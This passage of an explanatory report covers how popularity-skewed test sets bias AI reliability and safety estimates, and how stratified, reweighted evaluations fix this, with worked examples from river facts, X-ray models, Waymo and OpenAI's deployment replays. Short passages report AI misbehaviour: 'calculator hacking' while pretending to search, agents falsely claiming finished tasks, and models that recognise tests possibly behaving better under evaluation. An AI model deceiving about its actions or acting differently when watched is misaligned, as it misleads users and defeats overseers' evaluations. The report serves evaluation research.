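Gaikwad's multilingual experiment does not test the central claim, because its translated HarmBench prompts could only reveal harms already on HarmBench's list. The third step also looks too strong as a general rule. Yu and colleagues credit tests written by a language model with uncovering failures that nobody had anticipated, so automation can sometimes extend the list. It is still unclear whether it can do so for harms specific to, say, rural Nigeria. Gaikwad says the claim would be refuted if an automated attacker that started from an English-centred list found such harms as often as local evaluators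 do.

### Do few questions mean neglect?

How much evidence a test provides depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones, which depends only partly on the number of questions. Having 17 CBRN questions among nearly 195,000 therefore does not by itself show that developers neglect the subject.

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a red-team campaign would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign gets none, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Now suppose evaluators instead use a fixed list of prompts, and an unsafe model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. They would need about 4,400 prompts without harmful output to get equally strong evidence. The campaign's advantage depends on it succeeding much less often against safe models. If it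 also succeeded against 85% of them, even five unsuccessful campaigns would be weaker evidence than one in the first case.

Evaluators can learn very little from a large number of questions. HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests, includes four datasets that might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues found that on three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. An audit that counts questions would give these datasets full credit, although they barely distinguish between current models.

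Counts based on public benchmarks also leave out the tests that developers run themselves. An audit of MMLU and five other public benchmarks would not include the red-team exercises described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent system cards, or OpenAI's test conversations about self-harm and violence.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission private evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that evidence outside the public record cannot support public accountability. Their point about accountability is fair, but leaving out private evaluations means their percentages describe only the testing that outsiders can check.

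When a developer's public document lists a category of risk, outsiders know that the developer tested for it but often cannot tell how demanding the test was. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and cases tested. That result, in the model card for Claude 2, was that four of 328 prompts had produced harmful responses. But the developer had collected five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

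## Should common cases count for more in a safety score?

A reasonable objection is that a test should resemble real use, so if most requests concern common things, most test items should too. A failure that affects one user in a hundred matters more than an equally bad one that affects one in a million. A team that spends its budget on questions about obscure rivers may neglect errors that thousands of people meet every day.

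Software engineers argued for giving common cases more weight long before chatbots existed. John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs, published a paper on the operational profile in 1993 and explains the method in the StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. An operational profile lists a program's operations and the probability of each. Testers divide their test cases in the same proportions. In Musa's example, a call-forwarding service, processing fax calls gets 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85. The testers then count failures per unit of use, such as failures per million calls.

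A score that weights cases by how often they occur estimates expected failures per use. If an assistant fails on 3.15% of requests in real use, its developers can expect about 31,500 failures in the next million requests, provided the mix of requests stays the same. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology describe this as a much better measure of likely user experience than the alternatives, though only as accurate as the profile, which is the estimated mix of use. Musa argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none. He reports that customers' complaints about a telephone switching system fell by a factor of ten after AT&T adopted his methods. But the comparison is between two releases of one product, and the methods included much besides the profile.

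The objection is a reason to correct a popularity-skewed test, because such a test contains a larger share of common cases than real use does (90% instead of 60% in the invented example from the first section). It is an argument only against giving rare cases more weight than their share of use.

Within each operation, Musa's testers choose with equal probability among the kinds of input that make the program behave differently, regardless of how often each kind occurs. They also adjust the test for critical operations.

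### Four ways to weight the same results

Evaluators who know the failure rate in each stratum can combine the rates in several ways, and each supports a different claim. The table applies four weightings to the assistant in the invented example, which fails on 1% of head cases, 3% of torso cases and 12% of tail cases. The last column applies them to a second invented assistant, which has the same users but fails on 3% of head cases, 4% of torso cases and 6% of tail cases.

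| Weighting | Claim it supports | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share of use | How often the system fails per request | 3.15% | 3.70% |
| Equally across strata | How often it fails in the average stratum | 5.33% | 4.33% |
| By severity times likelihood | How much harm it does per request | Needs harm values | Needs harm values |
| By the worst stratum | How often it fails where it does worst | 12% | 6% |

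The first assistant scores higher when strata are weighted by share of use, and the second scores higher when strata are weighted equally or when only the worst stratum counts. Both rankings are valid. A company that wants fewer failures overall should choose the first assistant, while a public service that must work acceptably for everyone might choose the second.

An equal-weighted score depends on where evaluators draw the boundaries between groups. If they split the tail into three tiers that each have a 12% failure rate, the first assistant's equal-weighted score rises from 5.33% to 8%, although the assistant has not changed. Its use-weighted score stays at 3.15%. Equal weighting therefore makes more sense for groups that matter in their own right, such as speakers of different languages, than for tiers that evaluators define for convenience.

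The worst-stratum score is useful because it sets an upper limit on the overall failure rate. As long as the failure rates within the three strata stay the same, no change in the mix of requests can push the first assistant's overall rate above 12%. But the score ignores improvements in the other strata, and it often depends on the stratum with the least data. When several strata have few items each, the highest observed rate tends to be too high, because which stratum comes out worst partly depends on chance. Machine-learning researchers also train models to do well on their worst group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a medical imaging paper, describes GroupDRO as the standard method for this, and points out that such methods usually assume someone has already identified the groups.

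Weighting by severity times likelihood follows the usual definition of risk in safety engineering. It requires a value for the harm each failure does, which the invented example doesn't include. If every failure did the same harm, the tail would account for 57% of the first assistant's total harm, the same as its share of failures. If tail failures were five times as harmful as any others, the tail would account for 87%. If head failures were instead five times as harmful as any others, the tail's share would fall to 32%. Severity weighting can therefore give more weight to common cases as well as rare ones.

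Few safety benchmarks attempt it, but Yu and colleagues suggest a simple way to account for likelihood:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

One analysis estimated how often Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, would fail to refuse harmful queries in real use, based on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries, and hate or toxic language made up 0.14%. Multiplying each category's share of queries by its rate of unrefused requests gives about 1 unrefused self-harm query per 100,000 queries of all kinds, compared with about 7 for hate and toxicity. These figures are rough, because test requests may be harder to handle than typical queries on the same subject. They also don't account for severity. One bad answer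 to a suicidal person could easily do more harm than seven insulting paragraphs, and better data on frequency would not show whether it does.

### When weighting by use misleads

A use-weighted test gives little information about rare but serious harms. At the WildChat rate, a random sample of 2,000 queries would contain an average of one about self-harm. The model's response to that query would hardly affect the overall score and would be poor evidence of how it handles self-harm.

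Finding failures is a different task from estimating how often they occur. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, write that earlier studies often found the two aims in conflict, with a different way of choosing test cases working best for each. But in their own tests on 17 models that classify computer code, methods based on statistical sampling gave more dependable estimates without systematically finding fewer failures. It is unclear whether this holds for models that write free text, because the 17 models only assigned labels.

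Use-weighting can also hide failures that repeatedly affect the same people. If every user of the first assistant sends the same mix of head, torso and tail requests, the assistant fails on 3.15% of each user's requests. If instead all the tail requests come from 15% of the users, who send nothing else, it fails on 12% of their requests and about 1.6% of everyone else's. The use-weighted score is 3.15% in both cases.

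The second case could realistically arise with language. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which models did worse on messages in Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet than on the same languages in their own scripts. Many people habitually write that way, so they would run into the problem in most of their conversations. If those users gave up and half the tail requests disappeared as a result, the assistant's use-weighted failure rate would fall from 3.15% to about 2.4% even though the assistant had not improved.

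Adversaries are a further problem because they look for inputs that make the system fail. A telephone customer has no reason to seek out the features that fail, so last year's calls are a fair guide to next year's. But someone who noticed the first assistant's weakness could send only tail requests. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, they would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A request that nobody made last year can also become common soon after someone publishes it as a jailbreak. An attacker's success rate could even exceed the worst stratum's 12% failure rate, because that figure is an average over the tail and an attacker can search for the particular cases that fail every time.

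### Hidden subgroups in medical imaging

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much an average can conceal about models that detect conditions in X-rays. They use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subgroups on which a model may perform differently.

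Researchers tested how well a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays could detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured its AUC, a score for how well it ranks images with the condition above images without it. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for whether it had a drain. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on those without.

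About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so they dominated the average. They were also the less urgent cases, because those patients were already receiving treatment, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. (The three scores don't fit together exactly. With the same comparison images throughout, the overall score would have been about 0.91. But the gap between the subgroups is large.)

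This is only partly an argument against weighting by use. A hospital would want such a model mainly to find untreated collapsed lungs, so a test weighted by use would consist mostly of X-rays without drains. The evaluators' data had the wrong mix for that purpose, and nobody could correct it until someone noticed that drains mattered.

A model that detects hip fractures shows the problem on a smaller scale. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 fractures but about 7 of the 12 that the model missed. The model also detected only 90% of the fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle, though there were just 38 of them.

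Rarity alone did not predict which subgroups a model would do badly on. On a set of limb X-rays, a model had an AUC of 0.98 on images that showed metal hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal images, but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. One likely reason is that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this failure clinically unimportant because the disease is rarely urgent. A score weighted by severity would therefore give this common failure little weight.

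None of the four weightings helps with a subgroup that nobody has identified. Evaluators usually break results down by recorded attributes, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by unrecorded features of the image. Grouping images by how the model represents them internally can sometimes help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with the pneumothorax images, 84% of the images in a group with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. The same method found no useful division in the limb X-rays.

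### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had a very good average safety record in 2026 but a serious problem in one kind of situation. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo weighted the human figure towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so this is a use-weighted comparison.

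The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It studied about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below human drivers', counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This is good evidence that the cars crash less where they operate, although it rests on 64 crashes.

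The averages hide variation between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives the IIHS results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, partly because of the small sample there. Waymo's later figures, based on 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses measure different kinds of crash, but the contrast still shows the risk of judging a system by its worst stratum when that stratum has little data.

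The type of crash matters too. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo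 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the comparison is weak evidence about freeway driving. The comparison also counts injuries, so it leaves out cars that drive into a work zone without hurting anyone, even if they come close to workers. Waymo's data page breaks results down by city and type of crash, but has no category for construction zones. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, argues that safety assessments should account for differences in risk between regions, types of road and times of day.

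The DMV based the ban on repeated incursions, not on a comparison of injury rates, so the ban doesn't show that Waymo's cars injure more people on freeways than human drivers do. It is also poor evidence that Waymo tested too few construction zones before release, since the company knew about the problem by May and its cars still entered a closure in November. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it decides through a separate process before releasing new software.

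## How far does the skew distort reliability estimates?

A test limited to the most famous rivers would put GPT-5's share of unsupported claims about rivers at 26%. The share is about 38% when popularity tiers are weighted by page views, and about 50% when every river counts equally. Tests built from deliberately hard requests err in the other direction, with failure rates far above those in everyday use. A simple formula gives the size and direction of the error, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies can check it against real use, because users' conversations are private.

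### Calculating the error

Suppose evaluators divide real use into strata, and the system fails as often on a stratum's test items as on its real cases. Then:

expected test result − true failure rate = Σ (test share − target share) × failure rate

Here Σ means adding up the terms for all the strata. The test share is a stratum's share of the test items, and the target share is its share of the target distribution. For the invented assistant from the first section, the terms are:

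| Tier | Test share | Target share | Difference | Failure rate | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 90% | 60% | +30 points | 1% | +0.30 points |
| Torso | 8% | 25% | −17 points | 3% | −0.51 points |
| Tail | 2% | 15% | −13 points | 12% | −1.56 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 | | −1.77 points |

The test's expected failure rate is 1.38%, which is 1.77 percentage points below the 3.15% rate in use. Tail cases contribute the most to this gap because the assistant fails on them four times as often as on torso cases, even though the torso's share of the test differs more from its share of use than the tail's does.

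If cases are divided into only a head and a tail, the error in the measured failure rate is the tail's missing share of the test multiplied by the difference between the two groups' failure rates. If the tail's share of the test is 10 percentage points too small, and the system fails on 12% of tail cases and 1% of head cases, the measured failure rate is 1.1 points too low. If the system failed less often on tail cases than on head cases, the same shortage would make the measured rate too high.

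The same skew can make one model look more reliable than it is and another look less reliable. In Sun and colleagues' Head-to-Tail results, GPT-4 gave false answers less often on tail questions than on head questions, while Llama 2 gave them more often. With each popularity tier counting for a third, the overall rates of false answers are 19.6% for GPT-4 and 34.0% for Llama 2. A test with only head questions would have overstated GPT-4's rate by 3.7 points and understated Llama 2's by the same amount, reducing the gap between them from 14.3 points to 7.0. A skewed test therefore measures the gap between two models accurately only if the skew shifts both results by the same amount.

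The error disappears when the test has the same mix as the target distribution, or when the system fails equally often in every stratum. It can also disappear by luck. For the invented assistant, a test with 51% head, 36% torso and 13% tail items would produce the correct estimate of 3.15%, because the shortage of head items cancels out the shortage of tail items. If the assistant then improved on tail cases alone, the estimate would be wrong again.

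Evaluators can put an upper limit on the error even with only a rough idea of the failure rates. The error is at most the share of the test in the wrong strata multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the example, 30% of the items are in the wrong tier and the rates span 11 points, so the error is at most 3.3 points.

The formula leaves out differences within a stratum. If the tail items in a test are easier than the tail cases that users bring, the formula's result will be too low even when the test has the right number of tail items.

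### False precision

Evaluators often report a 95% confidence interval alongside a failure rate. The interval is usually *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of test items. It accounts for random variation in which items are sampled, but not for error from a test with the wrong mix of items.

At the expected result of 1.38%, the invented test of 2,000 items has an interval of 0.87% to 1.89%. With 20,000 items in the same proportions, the interval is 1.22% to 1.54%. Neither contains the true rate of 3.15%, and the larger test makes the wrong estimate look more certain. A test of only 100 items would probably find one or two failures. The usual formula is unreliable with so few failures, but an exact calculation for one failure in 100 gives an interval from almost zero to about 5.4%. That interval contains the true rate but is too wide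 to be much use.

Kawano, Li and Parker produced this effect with real ratings in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and chose which ones to continue from. They treated the collection as a complete population, so they knew the true average rating in each of its 63 groups. They then drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, and analysed these samples as if they were random.

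Chosen responses averaged 81.7 and rejected ones 54.1, so these samples made the chatbots look worse than they were. The sampling rule implies that about 40% of all responses were chosen ones. The formula above then gives an error of nearly 4 points on the 100-point rating scale.

The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average well below 95% of the time. When samples were drawn at random from each group, the intervals contained it 95.0% of the time with a tenth of the ratings and 94.8% with a fifth. Kawano and colleagues cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's warning that larger datasets make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

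Adding predictions from an AI judge, which could score every response cheaply, does not solve the problem. The judge's scores differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while users' own ratings differed by about 28, so the judge missed most of the difference that caused the bias.

The researchers built this bias into the samples, so its size is weak evidence of how biased real AI evaluations are. But it was no larger than the bias of a typical online opt-in survey, and the selection resembles what happens in practice. Kawano and colleagues point out that conversations with a deployed system often reach a human grader because someone flagged them or complained about them.

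A test that finds no failures can also give a falsely precise estimate. Kaur calculates that finding no failures in 520 prompts puts the failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, and that finding none in 2,100 puts it below 0.14%. Both limits apply only to the mix of cases tested. Suppose the test matches 90% of real use but omits the other 10%, perhaps because those users write in a language the test doesn't include. The system could fail on every omitted case, so the evaluators can conclude only that the overall failure rate is below about 10.5% with the smaller test and 10.1% with the larger one, a small improvement for four times as many prompts.

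Even for the tested mix, these limits may be too low, because many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts written from the same template. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a test provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

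### Reweighting published results

The river scores from Braslavski and colleagues show how much the mix can matter with a real model. GPT-5's scores of 0.74 for head rivers, 0.63 for torso rivers and 0.50 for tail rivers give very different totals, depending on the weights:

| How the rivers count | Factual precision | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Head rivers only | 0.74 | 26% |
| Each tier by page views (a third each) | 0.62 | 38% |
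| The dataset's own mix (81 head, 200 torso, 719 tail) | 0.55 | 45% |
| Each river once | about 0.50 | about 50% |

Weighting by page views comes closest to what a typical reader would experience, provided people ask chatbots about the same rivers they look up on Wikipedia. Counting each river once suits tasks such as using the model to write an entry for every river in an atlas. The head then has little effect on the estimate, because it contains only 81 of the 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page.

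That last figure is probably too favourable. Braslavski and colleagues left out rivers with stub pages, which make up more than half of the 40,914. The calculation assumes GPT-5 does as well on those rivers as on the dataset's tail rivers, which have fuller articles.

The distortion is smaller for cars. A head-only test would put the share of unsupported claims at 23%, compared with 29% when each tier counts for a third. For natural disasters, the figures are 12% and 21%, so the head-only test would understate the rate by almost half. For rivers, also giving the grader Wikipedia search results would cut the gap between the head-only score and the score weighted by page views from 12 points to 6.

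Safety tests can have the same problem when each category of harm contributes equally to the total. Yu and colleagues' adjustment, which multiplies the share of requests a model fails to refuse by the category's share of real queries, gives a rough idea of its size. The table adds two categories to the earlier figures for Claude 3 Haiku:

| Category | Test requests refused | Share of real queries | Estimated unrefused queries per 100,000 |
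|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxic language | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and estimates in its last two rows. It lists violence with a refusal rate of 80.6% and an estimate of 1,150, and sexual content with 84.8% and 120. The multiplication doesn't work in those rows as printed, and the appendix shows that the query shares are correct. The largest estimate therefore belongs to sexual content, not violence.

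The share of requests that the model fails to refuse varies about ninefold between categories, from 2.2% to 19.4%, but the estimated number of unrefused queries varies about a thousandfold. Overall, the model fails to refuse 10.4% of requests if the four categories are weighted equally, but 18.5% if they are weighted by their share of queries. Equal weighting makes the model look safer in this case because it gives too little weight to the most common category, which is also the one where the model refuses least.

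The query shares come from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such data can be unrepresentative. They offer the adjustment as a rough guide to relative exposure and have not checked its results against a deployed model's behavior.

### Failure rates in tests and in use

OpenAI can compare its own models' test results with their failure rates after release. In December 2025, it published a post about evaluations built from real ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) makes the comparison for four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations.

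One of the tests is Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports its results in system cards. The table compares some of GPT-5.4's results with its record in use:

| Category | Unsafe answers to the hard prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
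| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Taking 16.9% as the everyday rate for violence would overstate it by a factor of about 1,200. The prompts' difficulty explains only part of that gap, because the second column counts all of the model's answers and most conversations have nothing to do with violence. If about 0.08% of real requests were like the test's violence prompts, and the model failed on 16.9% of those and never on any others, its overall failure rate would match the observed 13.7 per 100,000.

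This is evidence against the general rule Yu and colleagues suggest, which is to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on deployment risk and add a safety margin. The rule makes sense when a test has too few of the cases on which a system fails, but not when the test is made up of such cases.

The same test also missed some failures. All four models scored 0.0% on its extremism prompts, although their extremism rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. The hard prompts therefore did not reveal that extremist content had become more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, the rates in use depend on an AI grader, and a grader that wrongly flagged just one answer in 20,000 would produce 5 false alarms per 100,000, enough to account for even the highest extremism rate.

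The hard prompts did about as well as guessing at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last one. In 13 cases, a category's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the score never changed.

Williams and colleagues did better by replaying ordinary conversations. They took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded it. This predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a failure rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

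A representative mix did not make every forecast accurate. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations gave no better forecasts overall than assuming that it would fail as often as GPT-5.2, though they did better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

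Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from the mix of conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and on conversations from its own period. Only the prompts differed, so any change in the failure rate came from the mix. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two sets of conversations came from the same product a few months apart, so this estimate indicates how much a modest change in the mix can matter.

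Forecasts are worse when they use an older mix of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found that the average error for three recent models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Across the five models they tested with WildChat, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to support a precise claim about either.

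The forecasts were worst for failures that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for the six categories of this kind were about 37 times as large as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of roughly a factor of 3 that they report for all categories, so a few extreme cases may account for much of the gap. Larger errors for these failures are still plausible, because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task, which is when they occur.

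Test and deployment results can also differ for reasons unrelated to the mix of items. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the items in each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will fail less often on test items than in deployment, even if the mix is right.

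OpenAI still uses the hard prompts for system cards and release decisions. This is reasonable, because replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Public comparisons of this kind seem scarce, and these all come from OpenAI studying its own models. They leave out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. None of them separates conversations by language or by how well known their subjects are, so they measure the effect of a test's whole mix of conversations and cannot isolate the effect of popularity skew.

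## How would a stratified safety test be designed?

In a stratified test, evaluators decide in advance how many items to take from each group of cases, draw them at random within the group, and weight each group's results by its share of the target distribution. Survey statisticians have used this method for about ninety years, and it applies to AI systems with few changes.

The design relies on a distinction that Hait (2026) makes in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* between the weights, which define the quantity being estimated, and the sampling, which determines where new information comes from. The two don't have to match, so evaluators can take a third of their items from the tail and still give the tail 15% of the total weight.

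### From the claim to the graded answers

The evaluators first write down the claim they want to make, such as "Over the next three months, this assistant will give an unacceptable answer to *x*% of the requests its users send." The claim specifies whose requests are included, over what period, and what counts as a failure.

Evaluators then list the strata. Each case in the target distribution must belong to exactly one stratum, and a stratum is worth having if its failure rate probably differs from the others or if somebody needs a separate figure for it. The number of strata grows quickly when evaluators cross several attributes. Three popularity tiers, ten languages and four kinds of situation make 120 strata, which would get about 17 items each in a 2,000-item test. It is usually better to cross attributes only where the combination matters.

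Each stratum needs its own sampling frame, because a list that works for common cases often has few rare ones. A log of real requests can cover all three tiers if the product already has users with rare needs. Otherwise, evaluators might take obscure entities from a database, or situations from incident reports and interviews. For a language with few recorded requests, they can draw subjects and situations at random from a list and ask native speakers to write a request about each. Evaluators should also state what each frame omits.

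To calculate failures per request, evaluators weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of requests, which they usually have to estimate. If the tail in the invented example made up 20% of use instead of 15%, and the head 55% instead of 60%, the assistant's true failure rate would be 3.70% instead of 3.15%. A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the weights. But if the evaluators publish the rate for each stratum, readers can recalculate the overall rate with better weights.

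After deciding how many items each stratum gets, the evaluators draw them at random. This gives every item a known chance of inclusion, which justifies the confidence interval. Evaluators could instead select items by another method, such as choosing the questions that best predicted earlier models' full scores. But Kawano and colleagues cite a study in which no method of this kind consistently beat a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to develop the method. This is a serious weakness because new models usually are more accurate.

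Finally, graders judge the answers by one standard, ideally without knowing which stratum an item came from.

### Combining the strata

Hait gives the formulas for the difference in performance between two systems. For the failure rate of a single system, they become:

estimated failure rate = Σ *w* × *f*

variance of the estimate = Σ *w*² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *n*

Here *w* is a stratum's weight, *f* is its failure rate, *n* is its number of test items, and Σ sums the terms over all strata. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate, a distance called the half-width. In practice, evaluators use the observed failure rates in both formulas.

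The second formula shows where more items would help. A stratum adds more uncertainty to the total if it has a large weight, a failure rate near 50%, or few items. Because the weight is squared, a small stratum can have a very uncertain failure rate and still add little uncertainty to the total. A narrow interval for the total therefore doesn't mean the evaluators have measured the tail well.

For a fixed number of items, the variance is smallest when each stratum gets a share proportional to *w* × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the results within the stratum. For pass-or-fail results, σ is the square root of *f*(1 − *f*). This rule is called Neyman allocation, and Hait credits it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It assigns more items to strata that have more use or whose results are harder to predict.

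### Dividing 2,000 items

For the invented assistant, with failure rates of 1%, 3% and 12%, Neyman's rule works out as follows:

| Tier | Weight | σ | Weight × σ | Share of items | Items out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 39.5% | 790 |
| Torso | 0.25 | 0.171 | 0.043 | 28.2% | 565 |
| Tail | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.049 | 32.3% | 645 |

The next table compares this with other ways of using 2,000 items. The half-widths are in percentage points and assume that the evaluators observe the expected number of failures.

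| Design | Items (head / torso / tail) | Expected result | Half-width, total | Half-width, tail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, no weights | 1,800 / 160 / 40 | 1.38% | 0.51 | 10.1 |
| Skewed, then reweighted | 1,800 / 160 / 40 | 3.15% | 1.67 | 10.1 |
| Proportional to use | 1,200 / 500 / 300 | 3.15% | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 667 / 667 / 666 | 3.15% | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Neyman | 790 / 565 / 645 | 3.15% | 0.66 | 2.5 |

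The unweighted skewed test has the narrowest interval for the total, but it is the only design whose expected result is wrong. Reweighting corrects that result but more than triples the interval's half-width, because 40 tail items now have to represent 15% of use. Those 40 items would produce about five failures, so the evaluators could say only that the tail's failure rate is probably between 2% and 22%.

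Giving the tail its proper share of the items cuts the half-width for the total to 0.75 points, and using Neyman's rule only reduces it to 0.66. An unstratified random sample of 2,000 requests from real use would have a half-width of about 0.77. In this example, stratifying therefore helps mostly by removing the bias and measuring the tail properly, and very little by making the total more precise.

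The precision gain is small because stratifying in proportion to use removes only the variation between strata, which is about 5% of all the variation in the example. The rest is variation within tiers, because most answers in every tier are acceptable and a few are not. Stratifying improves the precision of the total much more when cases in the same stratum give nearly the same result.

Equal allocation does almost as well as Neyman's rule here and doesn't require evaluators to guess the failure rates, but that is partly luck. If the assistant failed on 3% of cases in every tier, proportional allocation would be best, with a half-width of 0.75 points compared with 0.86 for equal allocation. Evaluators who have no idea of the failure rates lose little by starting with proportional allocation and then adding items to any stratum that would otherwise have too few to report.

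Costs can also change the division, since an item in a minority language may need one native speaker to write it and another to grade the answer. When costs are unequal, the number of items in each stratum should be proportional to *w* × σ / √*c*, where *c* is the cost of one item. If a tail item costs four times as much as any other, and the budget would pay for 2,000 of the cheaper ones, this rule gives about 598 head, 427 torso and 244 tail items, with nearly half of the money still going to the tail. The half-width for the total rises to 0.88 points.

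Suppose the evaluators use the Neyman design and find 8 failures in the head, 17 in the torso and 77 in the tail. The stratum rates are 1.0%, 3.0% and 11.9%, and the weighted total is 3.15%. Dividing all 102 failures by 2,000 would give 5.1%, which is too high because the test deliberately oversamples the tail.

The report should give results for every stratum as well as the total. Kaur proposes a reporting template with one entry per category of harm. Each entry includes the exact number of failures and trials, the number of responses per prompt, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, set before the results came in, and a definition of a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out one trial. Evaluators already have nearly all of this information.

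### Near-duplicate prompts

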